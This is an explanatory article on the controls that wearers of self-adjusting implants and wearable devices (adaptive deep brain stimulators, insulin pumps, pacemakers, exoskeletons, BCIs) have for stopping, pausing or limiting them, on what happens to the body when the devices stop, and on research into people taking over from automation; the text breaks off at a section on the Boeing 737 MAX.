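# How the wearer of an implanted or body-worn AI system can stop, restrict or silence it

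## What AI systems work inside or on the body, and what can a wearer tell them to stop?

Some medical and assistive devices measure what the body is doing, choose a response and carry it out without anyone's approval. They include brain stimulators that adjust their own current, implanted defibrillators, automated insulin pumps, powered limbs, and brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which record brain activity and turn it into commands, text or speech. These embedded systems may sit under the skin or on top of it. The wearer is the person whose body the device works on, not the clinicians, carers and makers who may also operate it. Most wearers can give their device some instructions, but which ones, and what happens in the body afterwards, vary a good deal between devices.

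### How a self-adjusting stimulator works

Medtronic's Percept, a deep brain stimulation (DBS) device for Parkinson's disease, is a fairly simple case. A generator, usually in the chest, sends electrical pulses to electrodes in the brain. Continuous DBS keeps the current at the level the clinician set. Adaptive DBS changes the current in response to brain signals, so it is a closed-loop device, meaning that its measurements of the body control its output. The *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025), which supports the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) approval of the adaptive feature, describes this cycle.

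The generator records local field potentials, the combined electrical rhythms of the nerve cells around the electrode, in a band between 8 and 30 Hz. It compares the strength of that signal with one or two thresholds. In single-threshold mode, the current rises while the signal is above the threshold and falls while it is below. In dual-threshold mode, the current rises while the signal is above the upper threshold, falls while it is below the lower one and holds steady in between. In both modes, the clinician sets the minimum and maximum current.

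According to *Could adaptive deep brain stimulation treat freezing of gait in Parkinson's disease?*, a device in single-threshold mode typically updates its estimate of the signal every 100 milliseconds, waits 200 to 500 milliseconds to check that a threshold crossing lasts, and then ramps to the new current over about 250 milliseconds. Dual-threshold mode can be much slower, since the clinician can set a wait of up to six minutes and a ramp of up to 30 minutes.

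This cycle doesn't learn. It only compares one number with one or two others, so "AI" is a loose term for it. Still, it changes the current in a person's brain all day on its own, so what the person can do about it matters just as much as with a more sophisticated algorithm. The question arises for many people, since more than 40,000 already had a Percept when the US approval came, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA approves Medtronic’s adaptive deep-brain stimulator for Parkinson’s disease*, and the adaptive software was already in those implants, disabled. A person who had surgery for a constant stimulator can therefore end up with a self-adjusting one without another operation.

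### The main families

Other stimulators use the same kind of loop with other signals. *Neuromodulation in 2035* (Denison and Morrell, 2022) reports that one epilepsy implant records activity where the seizures begin and stimulates only when it detects an abnormal pattern, for about three minutes a day on average. Morrell works for NeuroPace, which makes such implants. Some vagus nerve stimulators, which act on a nerve in the neck, respond to a fast rise in heart rate, because some seizures cause one. Closed-loop spinal cord stimulators for chronic pain measure how strongly the nerves respond to a pulse and adjust their output accordingly.

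An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) tracks the heart's rhythm and paces or shocks the heart when the rhythm meets its criteria for a dangerous one. An automated insulin pump takes readings from a glucose sensor every few minutes and raises, lowers or suspends insulin delivery. Powered knees and exoskeletons use load and joint angle to estimate which part of a step the wearer is in, and drive a motor to match. Many powered hands pick up signals from the muscles that remain in the arm. Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) for movement turn brain signals into movements of a cursor or robotic arm, or into stimulation of the wearer's own muscles. BCIs for speech turn attempted speech into text or a synthetic voice.

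Some of these devices use machine learning more than others. *Closed-loop neuromodulation* (Lu and Miao, 2026) lists a threshold trigger for the epilepsy implant, two thresholds for adaptive DBS, and a PID controller for spinal stimulators, which corrects according to the size of an error, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. It lists a trained classifier for BCIs that trigger an exoskeleton or muscle stimulation. Devices outside the review also vary. ICDs follow programmed criteria, and insulin pumps mostly use control equations, though some adjust to the wearer's recent insulin needs. Many powered legs follow rules for each phase of the step, while some powered hands use trained pattern recognition. Speech BCIs depend on neural networks that engineers train on the wearer's recordings.

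Roughly, the devices that keep a bodily function within bounds run on fixed rules, and those that carry out what the wearer is trying to do or say run on learned models. An error in the first group is a wrong dose or shock, while an error in the second is a movement or sentence the wearer did not intend.

### Five commands, and what each does to the body

"Stop" can mean at least five things to such a device. Take a Percept wearer whose clinician has set a floor of 2 milliamps, a ceiling of 4 and a fixed level of 3 for use when adaptation is off. The morning's medication takes effect, the brain signal weakens, and the device brings the current down from 3.5 to 2. The wearer then feels unwell and wants it to stop. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

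| Command | Meaning | Current afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | All output ends, including the therapy | 0 mA |
| Revoking autonomy | The device's own decisions end; a fixed or manual function goes on | 3 mA, constant |
| Narrowing the permitted range | The device goes on deciding, within tighter limits | Between 2.5 and 3.5 mA, say |
| Veto | One action, proposed or under way, does not go ahead | 3.5 mA, until the next adjustment |
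| Silencing | Speaking, sending or decoding ends; other functions may go on | 2 mA, still adapting, if only the sending ends |

The Percept has separate commands for the first two. For a full stop, the wearer taps OFF on a handset and confirms. Medtronic's *DBS therapy patient programmer Model TH91 for Percept™ neurostimulators* (2023) includes a warning at that step that symptoms might return, which for some people can be a serious medical emergency. To revoke autonomy, the wearer pauses adaptation, and the device enters its fallback mode, the simpler state it uses when automatic control ends. On the Percept, this is continuous stimulation at the level the clinician programmed. Pausing "is not the same as turning stimulation off", according to the FDA document. In the example, pausing increases the current by half.

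Only the clinician can narrow the range on this device. If the clinician has enabled these controls, the wearer can raise or lower the stimulation with arrow buttons and choose from preset groups of settings. An arrow turns grey at the limit. A veto is hardly practical here. In single-threshold mode, a change is over in well under a second, before anyone could feel it and reach for a handset. Vetoes make more sense for a powered arm that is about to close its grip, or a speech BCI that shows a sentence before voicing it.

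Silencing a speech BCI is simple, at least in principle, because stopping the voice doesn't affect the wearer's body. In a closed-loop system, silencing is harder to separate from the system's other functions. An adaptive stimulator can keep working if it stops transmitting its recordings, but if it stops sensing the brain it has nothing to adapt to, so silencing it this way amounts to revocation.

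Evidence suggests that some wearers have reason to want revocation in particular. During set-up in the ADAPT-PD trial, the basis for US approval, the single-threshold mode was unacceptable for 8 of the 43 people in whom clinicians could get it running, and the dual-threshold mode for 6 of 46, because it worked less well than continuous stimulation or had troublesome side effects. Six of the 85 people who enrolled later left because they did better on continuous stimulation. In a smaller study, *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, six of eight patients chose to stay on the adaptive setting, and the researchers had to deal with signal artefacts that made the device adapt wrongly. Participants in both studies knew when they were on adaptive stimulation, so expectation may have influenced these preferences. Whatever the reason for the preference, a device that can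 only be adaptive or off poorly serves someone who prefers continuous stimulation.

### From the magnet to the programmer

The first wearers of spinal cord stimulators could stop their devices more completely than most later wearers could. Fishman, Hatheway and colleagues, two of whom work for the manufacturer Medtronic, report in *History of SCS and patient-focused innovations* (2026) that until the late 1970s many of these systems drew their power by radio from a transmitter outside the body. Disconnecting the transmitter ended the therapy. Wearers could also adjust the stimulation within limits that a physician prescribed. But the equipment was bulky, and the materials that held the coil in place could inflame the skin.

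In the early 1980s, the battery and the off switch both moved inside the body. Medtronic's Itrel, which won US approval in 1984, came with a small patient programmer that again worked within limits set by a physician. Clinicians saw it as an advantage that the new design made it easier to keep patients from "arbitrarily modifying the therapy".

The implant also had a second control, a reed switch, whose metal contacts move when a magnet comes near. The idea came from cardiac pacing, where the switch let emergency room staff quickly turn off a "runaway" pacemaker. The magnet worked well as a stop control because it needed no battery or wireless connection and a stranger could use it, but any other magnet could also operate the switch.

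Magown and Brownstone (2016), in *A Canadian Winter Indirectly Inactivates a Deep Brain Stimulation System*, describe a 67-year-old man whose stimulator switched off whenever he went out into the cold. Tests at the clinic found nothing wrong. He spent two months looking for the source and at first blamed a neighbour's new dog fence. Then his reading glasses stuck to the chest pocket of his winter coat, which had two small magnets under the fabric. When the coat was zipped up, the magnets sat directly over the implant.

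The same letter cites a review of 172 people with DBS, 20 of whom had also had their stimulators switch off unintentionally, mostly at theft detectors and airport security gates. It cites unexpected switch-off rates of 18.7% in two older Medtronic models with reed switches and 3.4% in a newer model. But nobody had confirmed that magnetic interference caused these switch-offs, and Magown and Brownstone found no significant difference between the old and new models when they searched the FDA's incident reports. The case against the reed switch is therefore plausible, but the evidence is weaker than one might expect for a change that took a control away from the wearer. Fishman and colleagues nonetheless say reed switches disappeared from neurostimulators because of accidental deactivation. After that, only the patient's or the clinician's programmer could turn the therapy on and off.

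Some implants still respond to a magnet. According to the review *Cardiovascular implantable electronic devices*, makers of cardiac implants replaced the reed switch with the Hall sensor, an electronic detector of magnetic fields that behaves more predictably. The epilepsy implant that stimulates on detection still comes with a magnet that can pause it, as do vagus nerve stimulators. On a vagus nerve stimulator, a quick swipe of the magnet gives an extra dose to cut a seizure short, while holding it in place stops all stimulation until it is removed. LivaNova, the manufacturer, suggests taping the magnet down if need be. *Evolution of the Vagus Nerve Stimulation (VNS) Therapy System Technology* (Afra, Adamolekun and colleagues, 2021) reports that the magnet must be held for at least 65 seconds on models up to 2011, and for 5 or 10 seconds on the later ones that respond to heart rate. A LivaNova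 brochure (2022) mentions singing, public speaking and exercise as reasons to pause stimulation.

Where the programmer replaced the magnet, wearers used it, though less over time. In a five-year study of one spinal stimulator, which Fishman and colleagues summarise, 55% of patients were changing the strength of stimulation daily a month after surgery. By the five-year visit 29% were, and half had changed nothing since their previous visit. Much of the adjusting was a chore, because the right strength depends on posture. In 2012 Medtronic released a stimulator that sensed posture and adjusted the strength automatically, and about 90% of the patients in its trial intended to keep using that function. Some of what these devices now do on their own is therefore work that wearers were glad to give up.

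### Describing a control

In the conference poster *Volitional BCI*, Paschall, Beck and colleagues propose questions to ask about how a BCI starts and stops. Their design proposal has not been backed by a trial, but the questions also suit the other families.

The wearer of a Percept can switch it off or pause it, but the clinician decides which other buttons are available. The FDA rules the system out for people who can't work the control themselves, unless they can get the help they need.

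Controls also differ in whether they depend on the system they are meant to control. An external switch does not, but if a BCI infers from brain activity whether the user wants it running, a decoding fault may disable both the device and its off switch. The design also determines what the BCI does when it receives no signal. Paschall and colleagues distinguish positive gating, in which the BCI runs only if the user consents, from negative gating, in which it runs unless the user stops it. They also separate permission that the user must renew each time from permission that persists until the user withdraws it. If the user briefly loses the ability to signal, a BCI with negative gating and persisting permission keeps running. The Percept's handset does not rely on decoding, but it needs a charged battery and a charged communicator within a metre of the implant. To turn stimulation off, the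 wearer may have to hold the communicator directly over the implant.

Systems also differ in whether the user can tell what state the device and each of its functions are in. A connected Percept handset shows whether therapy is on. The man with the winter coat found out from his tremor, and Magown and Brownstone concluded that implants should come with diagnostic tools that patients can read themselves.

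The poster needs a heading for whether a command can be undone. When the coat accidentally stopped the man's stimulator completely, he could in principle turn it back on with his own controller. But his tremor returned while the stimulator was off, so he needed someone else to help him use the controller.

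## What happens to the body when the device stops?

The man whose winter coat switched off his brain stimulator came to fairly little harm. Other people with the same kind of implant have needed intensive care after it stopped, and a few have died. Silencing a speech BCI does not harm the body, but the wearer may have no other way to call for help.

Whether a device can stop safely depends mostly on whether someone can notice the problem and restore the therapy well before the wearer comes to serious harm. A heart with no rhythm of its own can go only seconds without its pacemaker. A person standing in an exoskeleton takes about a second to fall if it stops. Someone whose insulin pump stops has hours. After a brain stimulator stops, serious harm usually takes hours to days, if it comes at all.

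The therapy can also take longer to restore as time passes after the device stops. A wearer who becomes too shaky or confused to press the button has to wait for someone else to do it. If the battery is flat or surgeons have removed the implant, restoring the therapy requires another operation.

### When a brain stimulator stops

When a person with Parkinson's disease switches off deep brain stimulation (DBS), the symptoms return, tremor usually within minutes and stiffness and slowness more gradually. Most people get through this, but in rare cases they develop DBS withdrawal syndrome, which is dangerous. *Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes* (Pötter-Nerger, Löhle and Höglinger, 2024) sets out the German Society of Neurology guideline's criteria for the syndrome. Under these criteria, the stimulator that failed has been in place for many years and worked well, and the patient or the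 device has known risk factors. The Parkinson's symptoms suddenly get much worse, with fever, reduced alertness, disturbed sweating, blood pressure and other automatic functions, and a rise in creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle. Levodopa, the main Parkinson's drug, temporarily stops helping, but restoring the stimulation helps. In one group of patients, movement kept deteriorating even on more than 3 grams of medication a day.

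*Retrospective Multicenter Analysis of Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson's Disease Patients* (Ömercikoğlu Özden, Durmaz Çelik and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the few figures on how often this happens. It draws on the records of 210 people with Parkinson's and DBS at two Turkish university hospitals. Stimulation had stopped in 28 of them, and three of those 28 needed intensive care. The paper's headline figure of 1.4% is three out of all 210 (exact 95% confidence interval 0.3% to 4.1%). But the other 182 never lost stimulation, so they could not have had withdrawal. Among the 28 who lost stimulation, the rate is 10.7% (2.3% to 28.2%).

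For a wearer thinking of switching off, 10.7% is the more relevant figure, but it probably overstates the risk of a short stop. The study counted stops caused by flat batteries, faults and the removal of infected implants. It excluded people whose stimulation was switched off on purpose for programming or experiments. A wearer who switches the device off can usually switch it back on without waiting for an operation, as someone with a flat battery must.

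The three severe cases also show how hard it is to predict who is at risk. The German guideline's risk factors include more than five years of DBS in the subthalamic nucleus (a small structure deep in the brain), more than 15 years of disease, older age, and an excellent response to DBS that let the patient manage on little medication. None of the three Turkish patients was listed as having had the disease for more than 15 years, and only one, a 73-year-old woman, had had DBS for more than five years. The youngest, a 31-year-old man with a genetic form of Parkinson's, had had his stimulator for two years when it became infected. He developed pneumonia and respiratory distress, and deteriorated until surgeons implanted a new stimulator. Young age at onset is also on the guideline's list, but Pötter-Nerger and colleagues caution that the whole list is based on a handful of cases.

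Longer interruptions seem to be more harmful. The guideline cites a single-centre series of 434 people with DBS, 15 of whom had parts of the system removed because of infection and went without stimulation for two to three months. Twelve waited at home in poor condition. The other three had severe withdrawal and needed intensive care, and two of those three died. The rate of severe withdrawal was therefore 20%, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 48%.

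Azar, Jaber and colleagues (2022), in *Parkinsonism-Hyperpyrexia Syndrome*, list 11 cases in which the crisis followed a loss of stimulation. Three of these patients died, including the two whose deaths the guideline cites. The third died after doctors postponed replacing the battery because the patient took aspirin and might bleed. All eight survivors got their stimulation back. Case reports make the syndrome look deadlier than it is, since few doctors write up a flat battery that caused only a brief illness. They are better evidence on treatment, and they support the guideline's view that restoring stimulation early matters most. Surgeons normally wait six weeks to three months after an infection before implanting a new device. In a series of five people with withdrawal, they waited 23 days on average, and all five survived without another infection.

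Doctors may take a long time to suspect the device. Azar and colleagues treated a 76-year-old woman who arrived with fever and confusion that looked like an infection. Doctors replaced her battery only on her ninth day in hospital, and she began to improve within hours. In another case they list, doctors checked the stimulator of a man with fever and rigidity and found it switched off. He improved rapidly once they turned it on. A wearer in this state can't explain what has happened, so other people need a way to see that the device is off.

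For one patient, reducing stimulation was safer than stopping it. The 60-year-old man became manic after he started DBS. Switching the stimulators off ended the mania, but he developed the withdrawal crisis each time. During a later manic episode, his doctors turned the voltage down to a low level instead, which ended the mania without setting off the crisis.

Nobody knows exactly why withdrawal happens. One hypothesis is that the brain's movement circuits adapt to years of stimulation and come to depend on it, so that medication can't make up for its sudden loss. Ömercikoğlu Özden and colleagues think their results fit this hypothesis, and that only some people become extremely dependent. In most of their patients whose stimulation stopped, symptoms increased only temporarily, if at all.

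### What a wearer gives up by pausing adaptation

Pausing adaptation should carry little of this risk, because the brain still receives constant stimulation. The wearer loses only whatever benefit adaptation brought. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports the largest test of that benefit, ADAPT-PD, which was the trial behind the US approval. Its main group was 68 people, aged 62 on average, who were already stable on continuous DBS. They spent about a month on their usual settings, then up to two months while clinicians set up the two adaptive modes. Those who tolerated both modes then spent 30 days in each, in random order, and those who tolerated only one were assessed in that one. After that, they could stay on adaptive stimulation for about ten more months. They didn't know which adaptive mode they were in, but they knew they had left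 continuous stimulation.

Participants recorded their condition in a diary every half hour. The trial measured "on" time without troublesome dyskinesia, when symptoms were under control and involuntary movements were not a problem. Forty people completed the dual-threshold period and 35 completed the single-threshold one. A participant counted as a success if the adaptive mode reduced this time by less than two hours a day. In dual-threshold mode 91% succeeded, and in single-threshold mode 79% did, against a target of 50%.

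This test is fairly lenient, and the investigators changed its threshold after the trial began. According to the FDA, the new threshold was stricter, but changing it ruled out formal statistical confirmation. Bronte-Stewart's *Chronic Adaptive DBS Provides Similar "On" Time with Trend of Improvement* had earlier reported success rates of 95% and 92%, presumably using the original threshold.

The average change in good hours is more useful for judging what a wearer would lose. Medtronic's *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)* reports a gain of 1.3 hours a day in dual mode, from 12.3 on continuous stimulation to 13.6, and 0.6 hours in single mode. Individual results varied a lot. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22 people had more good hours in dual mode and 13 had fewer, while in single mode 13 did better and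 16 did worse. Quality-of-life scores did not change.

The same review compares the gain with the gain from starting DBS or another device-based therapy, which is often about three to five hours a day. So a wearer who pauses adaptation might lose about an hour of good time a day on average, though a sizeable minority would gain good hours. A wearer who turns the stimulator off might lose several hours a day.

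Most participants still wanted to stay on adaptive stimulation. Of the 45 who reached the evaluation stage, 44 continued with it, 27 in dual mode and 17 in single mode. Medtronic presents this as 98% preferring adaptive stimulation, which is generous because anyone who returned to continuous stimulation had to leave the study, and 23 of the original 68 had dropped out before the evaluation. A passage from the trial paper in HMP Global Learning Network's *Personalized, Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Effective in Patients With PD* puts the share with a "strong" or "somewhat" strong preference for adaptive stimulation at more than two-thirds. The questionnaire came from Medtronic, according to *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*.

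Koeglsperger and colleagues note that about 45% of participants preferred adaptive stimulation even though they had fewer good hours on it, according to their diaries. They suggest that people may value steadier symptoms or a greater sense of control, which a count of hours doesn't measure. The most common reason participants gave, at 66%, was that adaptive stimulation dealt with fluctuations in their symptoms. Participants' expectations may also have influenced their preferences. In a blinded study described in the same review, a different adaptive method, guided by faster brain rhythms, did reduce the time people spent with their most bothersome symptoms. UC Davis' registered trial, *Optimizing Adaptive DBS for Parkinson's Disease*, will compare continuous stimulation with two ways of programming adaptive DBS, also with blinding.

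During set-up and adjustment of the adaptive stimulation, participants had 60 side effects related to stimulation. Reprogramming resolved all but one, a case of insomnia. A wearer who has such a side effect at home can't reprogram the device but can pause it.

Pausing may be harder in practice than ADAPT-PD makes it look, because its participants had continuous settings that clinicians had tuned beforehand and that were known to work. Someone who has used adaptive stimulation for three years may have a fallback level that nobody has checked since, while the disease has progressed. The level also has to suit the adaptive range. One man in *Activity-dependent adaptive deep brain stimulation improves gait in Parkinson’s disease* had a range of 0.8 to 1.2 milliamps on the left side of his brain and a pause level of 1.0, so pausing could never change the current there by more than 0.2 milliamps.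 With a wider range, the jump can be much bigger. The algorithm in *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson’s disease* moved between half and all of each person's usual therapeutic level, so a pause at the wrong moment could double or halve the current, depending on where the clinician had set the fallback.

### Insulin that is already in the body

An automated insulin pump has a similar fallback. When the wearer turns off automatic control, or the pump goes too long without glucose readings, it typically returns to a basal rate, a background flow of insulin that the wearer and clinician have preset. Insulin already delivered keeps lowering blood glucose for several hours, whereas a brain stimulator's current stops affecting the nerves almost as soon as it is switched off.

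Suppose the preset rate is 1 unit an hour and the algorithm has been delivering 2.5 units an hour for the past two hours, because the wearer's glucose was high. That is 3 units more than the preset rate would have delivered. As a rough model, let the effect of each dose run out evenly over four hours, so that a dose from *t* hours ago has a fraction 1 − *t*/4 of its effect left. Adding this up over the two hours gives

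1.5 × (2 − 0.5) = 2.25 units

of extra insulin that has yet to act. If one unit lowers this person's glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, the extra insulin will lower it by about 5.6. A wearer who ends automatic control at 9 mmol/L, with no more food to absorb, would therefore drift down to about 3.4, which is below the usual threshold for hypoglycaemia of 3.9. (The figures are invented, and real insulin doesn't act quite so evenly.)

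If the algorithm had stayed on, it would probably have predicted the fall in glucose and suspended delivery. Two hours of suspension would have withheld 2 units of insulin and cancelled most of the excess, but the pump delivers those 2 units at the preset rate. Turning off the algorithm can therefore make the next few hours more dangerous, even though the preset rate is safe on an ordinary day. A better fallback would reduce delivery to account for the insulin still acting before resuming the preset rate, or at least show the wearer how much insulin is still acting and keep the low-glucose alarm on.

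After an insulin pump stops completely, the insulin already in the body keeps working for a few hours, and the wearer may feel fine. But these pumps deliver only fast-acting insulin, so a wearer with type 1 diabetes has no long-acting insulin in reserve. Once the last doses wear off, glucose and acidic ketones build up in the blood, and life-threatening diabetic ketoacidosis can follow within hours. Suspending the pump briefly, such as for a shower, is routine. For a longer stop, the wearer needs insulin from another source, and the pump should keep reminding them of that.

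### A heart that depends on its pacemaker

Some people with pacemakers have a reasonable heart rhythm of their own and would notice little if pacing stopped for a while. Others have almost none, and if their heart produces no beats when pacing stops, they lose consciousness in roughly ten seconds and can die within minutes. They have no time to find a handset and restart pacing before they pass out. A full stop that the wearer can trigger alone is therefore the wrong control for a pacemaker.

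Revoking a device's autonomy still makes sense, because the device may be able to keep working without it. Most pacemakers respond to a magnet by pacing at a fixed rate and ignoring the heart's own beats, so they stop making decisions but continue to pace. This helps when electrical interference, for instance from a surgeon's cutting tool, might be mistaken for the heart's own beats. Fixed-rate pacing carries some risk, because a pulse that lands at the wrong point in a natural heartbeat can, rarely, set off a dangerous rhythm. On most ICDs, the magnet suspends the shocks while any pacing continues, so the wearer or a doctor can stop the shocks without affecting the pacing that the heart may depend on. Turning the shocks off permanently is a separate, ethical decision.

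Clinicians test how much a patient depends on a pacemaker by gradually lowering the pacing rate and watching whether the heart's own rhythm appears. If it doesn't, they raise the rate again. They can do this test safely because they are watching a heart monitor and can restore pacing immediately, which a wearer at home can't do.

### Legs that lose power

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of industrial machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to a controlled halt, then cuts it. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, because a machine without power can't start moving again and crush someone.

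In an exoskeleton that holds up a paralysed person, the danger may come from the loss of force, not from movement as that reasoning assumes. The effect of a category 0 stop depends on the joints. If the gears are hard to turn backwards, the legs stay more or less rigid and the person may topple over. If the joints turn freely, the knees fold. In either case, someone who can't feel or move their legs can do little to save themselves beyond using their crutches.

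The safer first response for a standing wearer is therefore a category 2 stop, in which the exoskeleton finishes or abandons the step, brings both feet to the ground and holds the position under power. If the wearer wants to get out, a category 1 stop should follow, in which the motors lower the wearer into a chair before losing power. A category 0 stop is right once the wearer is sitting. It is also right if a faulty motor is forcing a joint beyond its natural range, because a fall may then do less harm. The device must detect the wearer's posture to choose between these stops, and it needs enough battery charge to complete the one it chooses. If the battery fails completely, every stop becomes category 0.

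A powered knee raises the same problem on one leg. If the motor loses power while the foot is in the air, the wearer may stumble. If it loses power while the knee is bent and carrying weight, as on stairs, the knee can buckle. Some microprocessor-controlled knees stiffen against bending when their battery runs out, so the wearer can still stand on the leg. The stiffness makes walking awkward, so this fallback is meant only for getting home.

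A system that combines a robot with muscle stimulation has two outputs to stop. Gil-Castillo, Herrera-Valenzuela and colleagues (2024), in *A new modular neuroprosthesis suitable for hybrid FES-robot applications and tailored assistance*, built a system that makes leg muscles contract by sending current through the skin and can work alongside a wearable walking robot. Their design requirements included an immediate stop of stimulation, limits on its intensity and automatic fault detection. Each stimulation unit has its own on/off switch and a connection to a shared emergency button. An immediate stop protects the wearer well against too much current. But if the stimulated thigh muscle is keeping the knee straight, cutting the current removes that support, as cutting power to a motor would, so the robot would have to take over the load first.

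### Stopping in stages

A sequence of small steps suits all of these devices better than a single off button. The wearer first turns off the adaptation, then has the device settle at a fixed setting, then tapers the output, and finally stops the device. They can halt at any step and go back from most of them. The steps differ from device to device.

| Step | Brain stimulator | Insulin pump | Pacemaker | Exoskeleton |
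|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation off | Current stops following the brain signal | Dose stops following the glucose readings | Pacing stops following the heart's own beats | No new step begins |
| Fixed setting | A constant level that the clinician has recently checked | Preset rate, after allowing for insulin still acting | Fixed-rate pacing | Both feet down, position held under power |
| Taper | Gradual reduction, with medication if needed | Change to injected insulin, with an overlap | Clinician lowers the rate while watching the heart | Motors lower the wearer into a chair |
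| Full stop | No current, with a quick way to restart | Pump off once the injected insulin works | Only if the heart manages alone | Power off once the wearer is seated |

On the Percept, a pause completes the first two steps at once. If the fixed level is well above or below the current being delivered at that moment, a gradual change might be more comfortable than a jump. Where the arrow buttons are enabled, the wearer can use them to lower the current gradually as far as the clinician's limit, but the handset cannot taper it automatically from there to zero.

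There is little evidence for tapering DBS. The manic patient tolerated low stimulation but not a complete stop. However, he was only one person, and his doctors kept him at the low level rather than tapering to zero. The German guideline also suggests reducing dopamine agonists, another group of Parkinson's drugs, slowly to avoid a separate withdrawal syndrome, though it notes that the benefit of going slowly is unproven. Since DBS withdrawal can take days to appear, a ramp of a few minutes is unlikely to prevent it, but it would give the wearer a chance to feel symptoms returning and turn the stimulation back up while they can still work the handset. A taper that lets the body readjust would presumably need to last days or longer, with a clinician adjusting the medication alongside it.

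Stopping in stages also prolongs the harm when the device itself is causing it. A person whose stimulator is causing painful jolts doesn't want to wait for a taper, so they should still have the immediate OFF command. A brief stop is acceptable because a few minutes is short compared with the hours or days that withdrawal usually takes. The greater danger is that the stimulator stays off unnoticed, so after an immediate stop the handset should keep warning the wearer, and preferably a carer as well, until someone restarts the therapy or confirms that it should stay off.

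How much the wearer can reverse also depends on the device. Someone with a deep brain stimulation (DBS) implant can use the handset to turn stimulation back on after a pause or a full stop, as long as the implant has power. An insulin pump can resume delivery but can't remove insulin it has already delivered, so the wearer may need to eat sugar to counteract it. An exoskeleton can raise its wearer from a chair, but usually not from the floor.

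## What do other automated systems show about taking back control?

A wearer who pauses a device either takes over some of its work or leaves that work to a fixed setting. Pilots, drivers and plant operators have taken over from automatic systems for decades, and researchers have studied what goes wrong when they do. Researchers have also studied, mostly mathematically, whether a system that learns or plans will keep accepting a stop command.

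### Why people get the hardest part of the job

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how designers of industrial plants automated the tasks they could and left the rest to the operator. The operator usually had to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed. Automation had removed the easy parts of the job and made the remaining work more difficult.

Manual skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. An operator who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner, and has to take over when something is already wrong. An operator who must take over at once also has very little information about the current state of the process. In manually controlled plants, operators would come into the control room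 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing.

A person who has used an automated insulin pump for years may be in the same position when the pump fails. They have to work out each dose from the meal, the glucose reading and the insulin still acting, as they once did, perhaps while ill and with a broken sensor. Someone with an adaptive brain stimulator has no such skill to lose, because nobody adjusts the current by hand several times a second, so they depend on the device's fallback setting.

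According to experiments that Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens, so alarms have to do the monitoring. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Wearers can often feel when their therapy goes wrong, an advantage they have over plant operators. But as Bainbridge warned, an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. For example, if an insulin pump's tube works loose and some of the insulin leaks out, glucose starts to rise, the algorithm delivers more insulin, and the readings stay close to normal until the pump reaches its limit. The wearer would get an earlier warning if the pump showed how far delivery had risen above the usual amount.

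Later research on automation named some of the resulting errors. Complacency means checking a system less because it has been reliable. Automation bias means trusting its output over other evidence, as when a pump wearer feels shaky but eats nothing because the screen shows a normal glucose level. Mode confusion means thinking the system is in one state when it is in another. In 1992 an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, probably because the crew had entered 3.3 as a descent angle in degrees while the autopilot was in a mode that interpreted it as a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute. A pump wearer can make the same kind of mistake by believing the algorithm is still correcting high glucose when the pump has lost the sensor signal and quietly returned to its preset rate.

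To counter the loss of skill, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or training them on a simulator. Wearers could similarly pause the device now and then while they are well, at first in the clinic. These pauses would also test whether the fallback setting still works.

### How long a takeover takes

Most measurements of takeover come from cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle and then signal the driver to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on these handovers. They measure takeover time from that signal to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One analysis they cite, covering 520 cases, found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79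 seconds. In 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds.

Drivers' average time to take back control is a poor basis for design, because most respond quickly but a few take much longer. Researchers commonly give distracted drivers 7 seconds of warning, which some studies found too short, and recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated that the recommended times gave drivers about 6 seconds more than the 2.65 seconds they needed on average. If the warning comes much earlier, drivers may mistake it for a false alarm.

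A driver taking over from an automated car doesn't regain full control as soon as they start to steer. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) reports two simulator experiments in which steering and speed took eight to ten seconds to settle after the takeover. Heart rate and skin conductance took longer. Adding the time drivers take to respond suggests that a typical driver needs more than ten seconds to get from the car's takeover request to steady driving. But in the real-vehicle tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles*, two cars issued the request only about half a second before they left the lane.

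All these drivers were awake and sitting at the controls. A wearer may be asleep, shaking or away from the handset, so the driving figures probably overstate how well someone with an implant could take back control. Bainbridge considered manual shutdown workable if the process can run on for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For failures that develop in seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. By this test, most insulin pumps and brain stimulators can keep running until the wearer steps in, but an exoskeleton whose wearer is standing, or a pacemaker its wearer needs to stay alive, must switch safely to its fallback mode by itself.

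### The cut-out switches on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a stop control and a standard procedure for using it. Two of the aircraft still crashed, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. All 346 people on board the two flights died, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *A Gap*.

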